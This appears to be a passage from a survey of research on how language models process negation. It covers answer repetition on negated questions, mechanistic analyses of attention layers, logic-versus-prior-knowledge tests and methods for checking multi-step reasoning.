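GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in more than half the cases. The researchers didn't test OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger models, so these results don't show how well the best models do. But a failure rate of 40 to 52 percent in commercial models from 2026 is surprisingly high for such short questions.

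One reason for caution is that the questions are strange. GPT-5.6 Luna, which checked them, was told to judge grammar and not naturalness, and to accept questions that would be unusual in conversation. Someone who reads "What is not the capital of Spain?" may assume the "not" is a slip and answer "Madrid". Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it, which would also make sense if they treated the "not" as a mistake. The researchers instead attribute this to a correction too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer. Giving the same questions to people, as was done for *CONDAQA*, would help to decide between these explanations.

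A changed answer can also be wrong. If someone has two occupations and the model gives one in answer to the original question and the other in answer to the negated question, the second answer counts as a success even though it is false.

A further problem is that each model tended to give the same few answers to negated questions, such as "Paris" for a capital. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the model repeated the original answer more often when it was one of these favourites. "What is not the capital of France?" should therefore be harder for a model that favours "Paris" than the same question about Spain, though the negation is identical.

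The researchers also trained Gemma 3 12B to stop repeating itself. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its rate of changed answers on one benchmark from 58 to 97 percent. But the variety of its answers, measured as the share that were not the most common answer of their type, fell from 91 to 8 percent, because the model had mostly learned a stock reply. When the stock reply was itself the original answer, the rate of changed answers fell from 34 to 19 percent. The researchers' own method, which demands a larger correction when the model is more confident, kept most of the variety and raised the rate in those cases to 40 percent. A model can evidently score almost perfectly on pairs like these without ever working out what to exclude. Such a test should include enough pairs in which the negation rules out a likely stock reply.

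### What happens inside the model

A model can get a negated question wrong because the "not" had no effect on its output, or because the effect was too weak. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases with 162 questions, each written in four templates, for a total of 648 pairs with and without the "not". In one pair, the model has to predict the next word after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and after the same text without "not". Each pair has two candidate words, such as "frog" and "mammal", and the model is right if it scores the correct one higher.

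Six open models got 92 to 97 percent of the plain versions right but only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones. Llama 3.1 got 95.2 percent of the plain versions and 50.5 percent of the negated ones right, so it must have answered both versions correctly in 45.7 to 50.5 percent of pairs, although it averages 73 percent on single items.

Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding "not" shifts the model's preference towards the word that is right under negation, even if the answer doesn't change. Sensitivity was between 95 and 98 percent for all six models. So the models nearly always responded to the negation, but about half the time the shift was too small to change the answer. A pair score doesn't separate these cases from ones where the model ignored the "not".

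Later attention layers seem to be one cause of the errors on negated prompts. They promote words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" for "amphibian". When the researchers stopped these layers from bringing in information from most of the sentence, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent for Mistral. They report the best result over all possible starting layers, so the true benefit is probably a little smaller. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an association was overriding a negation the model had partly processed. This is close to the concern raised in the founding papers, except that here reasoning and pattern matching were competing inside the same model.

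They then traced how Llama and Mistral process the negation. Early layers carry information about the "not" to the word it negates. In the middle layers, attention carries a combined result to the end of the prompt. When translated into words, that result is often a suitable alternative, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "inland" for "not near the ocean". They used a language model to label the results. It labelled over 80 percent of the examples as containing such words, and over 30 percent as showing signs that the model being studied was also suppressing the negated concept.

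*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* describes something less impressive: models weaken the original answer and promote a favoured one of the same type. The questions may account for some of the difference. "Not a gas" leaves only a few possibilities, which a model may have learned as ready-made opposites, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world. A model might handle the first kind of negation well and the second badly, so researchers should report results for each kind separately.

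### When the negation contradicts what the model knows

Adding "not" to a familiar fact usually makes it false, so a negated item can be hard because the model has to set aside what it knows. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, studied this conflict between logic and prior knowledge with 1,800 logic problems. They filled nine rules of inference with either true statements, such as "all siameses are cats", or false ones, such as "all cats are siameses", so the content varied while the rule stayed the same. The model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from the premises, regardless of whether the statements were true.

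They tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on these problems and five other datasets. On average, the models got 72 percent right when the content agreed with the facts and 58 percent when it didn't. On the new problems, they scored 84 percent when the rules didn't involve negation and 73 percent when they did.

Negation also widened the gap between familiar and counterfactual content. The gap was very small for the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" but about 32 points for "P or Q; not P; therefore Q". One rule also uses "if" and the other "or", so this compares slices rather than minimal pairs. A cleaner test would keep the rule and negate the statements inside it, for example by replacing "all siameses are cats" with "no siameses are dogs".

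Joishy and colleagues also lengthened some problems by inserting extra links, so that "if P then Q" became "if P then R" and "if R then Q". The extra steps didn't widen the gap between familiar and counterfactual content, and they barely lowered accuracy, whereas negation in these problems went with a clear drop. This casts some doubt on the DRAGON paper's assumption that negation is a sign of multi-step reasoning.

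As a remedy, they first asked the model whether a statement was believable, then asked in a separate turn whether it followed logically. Accuracy on rules with negation rose from 73 to 79 percent, and the gap between familiar and counterfactual content halved to 7 points across all the datasets. So part of the trouble with negation seems to come from the conflict with known facts, not from the logic.

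### Evidence on the steps themselves

Getting both versions of a question right shows that a model uses the marker, but not that it carried out several steps. A model may correctly label "whales are not fish" as true because that sentence appeared often in its training data. Getting the edited version wrong doesn't prove that the model failed because of the extra step, since the edit may also have made the question longer or less familiar.

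Three kinds of evidence would show more directly whether a model carries out the steps. The easiest to collect is the model's answer to each step on its own. For the question about Mozart, the researcher also asks where he was born and who the mayor of Salzburg is. If the model knows both facts but can't answer the full question, it has failed to combine them. If it answers the full question without knowing where Mozart was born, it must have reached the answer another way.

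The researcher can also change the result of a step. Suppose a passage states that Mozart was born in Graz, and the researcher tells the model to rely on it. If the model uses his birthplace to find the mayor, it should now name the mayor of Graz. If it still names the mayor of Salzburg, it has probably either recalled the answer without using the birthplace or rejected the false premise. Using an invented composer would remove the second possibility.

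With an open model, the researcher can make the change inside the network. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* does this for negation. It calculates the average difference that a negation makes to the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, then subtracts it while the model processes negated questions. In Gemma 3 12B, this restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases, so the model had been using that signal. In Qwen3.5 9B, a similar intervention raised the share only from 1 to 12 percent, so the method doesn't work equally well in every model. For a two-step question, the researcher could replace the model's internal representation of Salzburg with that of Graz and see which mayor it names.
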